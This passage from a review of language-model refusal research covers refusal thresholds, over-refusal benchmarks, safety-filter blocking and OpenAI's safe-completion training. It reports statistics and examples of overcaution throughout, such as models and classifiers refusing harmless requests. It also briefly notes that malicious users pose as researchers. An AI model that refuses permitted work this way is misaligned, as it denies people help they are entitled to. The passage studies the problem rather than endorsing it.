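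The researchers gave 13 models the same requests under every prompt. They counted refusing an unsafe request as a hit and refusing a safe one as a false alarm. The table reports each effect size as a partial η², which is the share of the variation not explained by other factors that a given factor explains.

| What varied | Effect on the criterion | Effect on sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| The model | 0.942 | 0.914 |
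| The prompt's priority | 0.286 | 0.080 |
| How explicit the prompt was | 0.188 | 0.014 (not significant) |

All 13 models were readier to refuse when prompts prioritised refusal than when they prioritised answering, with an average c of 0.302 and 0.553 respectively. At the average sensitivity of about 2.4, these criteria imply that a model would refuse about 81% of unsafe requests and 7% of safe ones when the prompt prioritises refusal, and 74% and 4% when it prioritises answering. More explicit prompts also made models readier to refuse, with the average c falling from 0.506 for vague prompts to 0.363 for the most explicit.

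Signal detection theory predicts roughly this result, because a system prompt changes the model's priorities but provides no new evidence about any request. The small effect on sensitivity also differed in direction from model to model.

#### Whether the models refused too readily

Both averages are positive, so the models leaned towards not refusing. This counts against a simple version of the claim that training has made models too ready to refuse, but the best criterion can also be positive when unsafe requests are rare. If 1% of requests are unsafe, a c of 0.302 is best when a harmful answer is about 48 times as bad as a false refusal, and a c of 0.553 is best when it is about 27 times as bad. At that rate of unsafe requests, the models refuse too readily if the true ratio is 10, and not readily enough if it is 100.

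The sign of c also depends on what counts as a refusal. Gupta and Tanwisuth counted clarifying questions and partial help as non-refusals, so they scored a miss when a model answered an unsafe request with only a safe alternative. Pattison and colleagues treated similar responses as failures to help, and their results give a strongly negative c. The two studies also used different requests, so the scoring may explain only part of the difference in c.

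The labels for partial help were also unreliable. A small language model, Llama-3.1-8B, classified the responses without seeing the requests. Gupta and Tanwisuth had one person label 105 responses, and the automated labels agreed with that person's on 72. But they agreed on only 5 of the 27 responses that the person considered safe partial help. The automated process labelled 15 of the other 22 as full compliance and 6 as refusals.

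The comparison between models is weakest for the most advanced ones. Ten models received 850 requests, but GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro received only 28 to 30 because of cost. Only eight of the 28 requests common to all 13 models were unsafe, so a single request could change a hit rate by 12.5 percentage points. Gemini's d′ of 4.08, the highest in the study, is therefore weak evidence of how it compares with Astra (3.14) or Claude (2.88). The main result does not depend on these three models. Without them, the effect of the prompt's priority was 0.360 on the criterion and 0.063 on sensitivity.

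These studies measured models' threshold for refusing, but not their estimates of how likely each user was to be malicious. Pattison and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Zhao and colleagues that found that models represent the harmfulness of a request separately from the decision to refuse it. Experimenters could use that separation to test whether models that refuse too often overestimate harm or refuse even when they estimate that harm is unlikely.

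### False refusals in deployed models

Recent models refuse few of the harmless requests in older tests. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) tested several models, including OpenAI's GPT-5 mini and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. Counting only unanimous refusals that the models wrote themselves, it found rates of 0.4% to 2.8% on XSTest. On FalseReject, a newer set of harmless requests designed to be harder, the rates were 15% to 45%. Developers have therefore not eliminated over-refusal, although these rates do not measure how often ordinary users encounter it.

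A refusal may come from a separate filter rather than the model. A provider can run a classifier that blocks requests before or while the model answers, and another filter that checks the finished answer. On the hard part of OR-Bench, a classifier blocked 17.4% of the harmless requests to Opus 5, and the model itself refused another 6.2%. The classifier therefore caused nearly three quarters of the apparent over-refusals, and retraining the model to be less suspicious would not affect those.

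The measured refusal rate also depends on how refusals are counted. A common shortcut is to search responses for stock refusal phrases. Across all the requests in the study, this gave GPT-5 mini a refusal rate of 33%, compared with 21% when a judge assessed the responses, because the model often opened with a refusal and then answered. For Opus 5, which refuses in a more conversational style, the shortcut gave 7%, compared with 11.5% from the judge.

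Models that process speech may over-refuse more. In *AOR-Bench* (2026), Gemini-2.5 refused 66% of harmless audio requests that resembled harmful ones. Every model's rate fell when the researchers added a written description of the background. This suggests that missing context is part of the problem, which is consistent with over-refusal coming from poor evidence. But the description helped the models distinguish harmless requests from harmful ones only if they still refused harmful requests about as often as before.

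### Partial answers and clarifying questions

A model can answer a request fully, answer it partially, or refuse. Suppose a full answer to a malicious user does 100 units of harm and refusing a harmless user does 1. If the model can only answer fully or refuse, it should refuse when the probability of malice exceeds about 1%. Suppose a partial answer does 10 units of harm if the user is malicious and 0.3 if the user is harmless. With this third option, the model should answer fully below about 0.3%, answer partially between 0.3% and 6.5%, and refuse only above 6.5%.

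OpenAI adopted a policy of this kind for GPT-5. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, explain that earlier models learned to refuse a request if it sought advice on wrongdoing or resembled such a request too closely. They gave one of those models, o3, two differently worded requests for the same technical details about igniting a pyrotechnic material. It answered the neutral version fully and refused the one that sounded slightly more suspicious.

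Yuan and colleagues say that o3 relied too heavily on the user's apparent intent. However, the published excerpt of its reasoning before the refusal contains a reference to a rule against instructions for weapons, but no suspicion of the user. The wording clearly mattered in this example, but the model may have been classifying content rather than inferring malice.

Under the newer method, called safe completions, training scores the response instead of checking whether the model correctly refused. One score, s, measures how safe the response is, and another, h, how helpful it is, both from 0 to 1. The reward is

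r = h × s.

A dangerous answer earns no reward, however helpful it is. If a bare refusal has a helpfulness of 0.1 and a safe partial answer has 0.6, the partial answer earns six times the reward of the refusal. The model can earn this reward without estimating the probability that the user is malicious.

To isolate the effect of the method, Yuan and colleagues trained two otherwise similar models, one with refusals and one with safe completions. Human reviewers rated 87% of the refusal model's responses safe and 90% of the safe-completion model's. They found the safe-completion model more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal model more helpful in 30%. However, the safe-completion model gave unsafe responses slightly more often to malicious requests about illicit activity, though the researchers think most of these responses were less serious. The company that developed the method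 ran the comparison.

Safe completions reduce the harm of both errors but don't remove them. GPT-5 withheld details that o3 had given in response to the neutral wording, so a licensed fireworks technician would have received less help from GPT-5. It withheld them because the content was dangerous, and greater trust in users would not have changed that. Intent still matters when a user states a wish to do harm. Under OpenAI's policy, the model should then refuse even information that it would otherwise give. *ALTSTEER* (2026) takes a more conservative approach, keeping the same boundary for refusal but adding explanations and safe alternatives to the refusals.

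Models can also ask clarifying questions. In Gupta and Tanwisuth's study, prompts that prioritised clarification raised the share of responses that did so from 32% to 47%. A question helps only if harmless and malicious users answer it differently. Yuan and colleagues note that people seeking dangerous details often claim to be doing security research or coursework, and a malicious user can give the same explanation when asked. Questions are more useful when a request is ambiguous for innocent reasons, because the user then has no motive to mislead the model.
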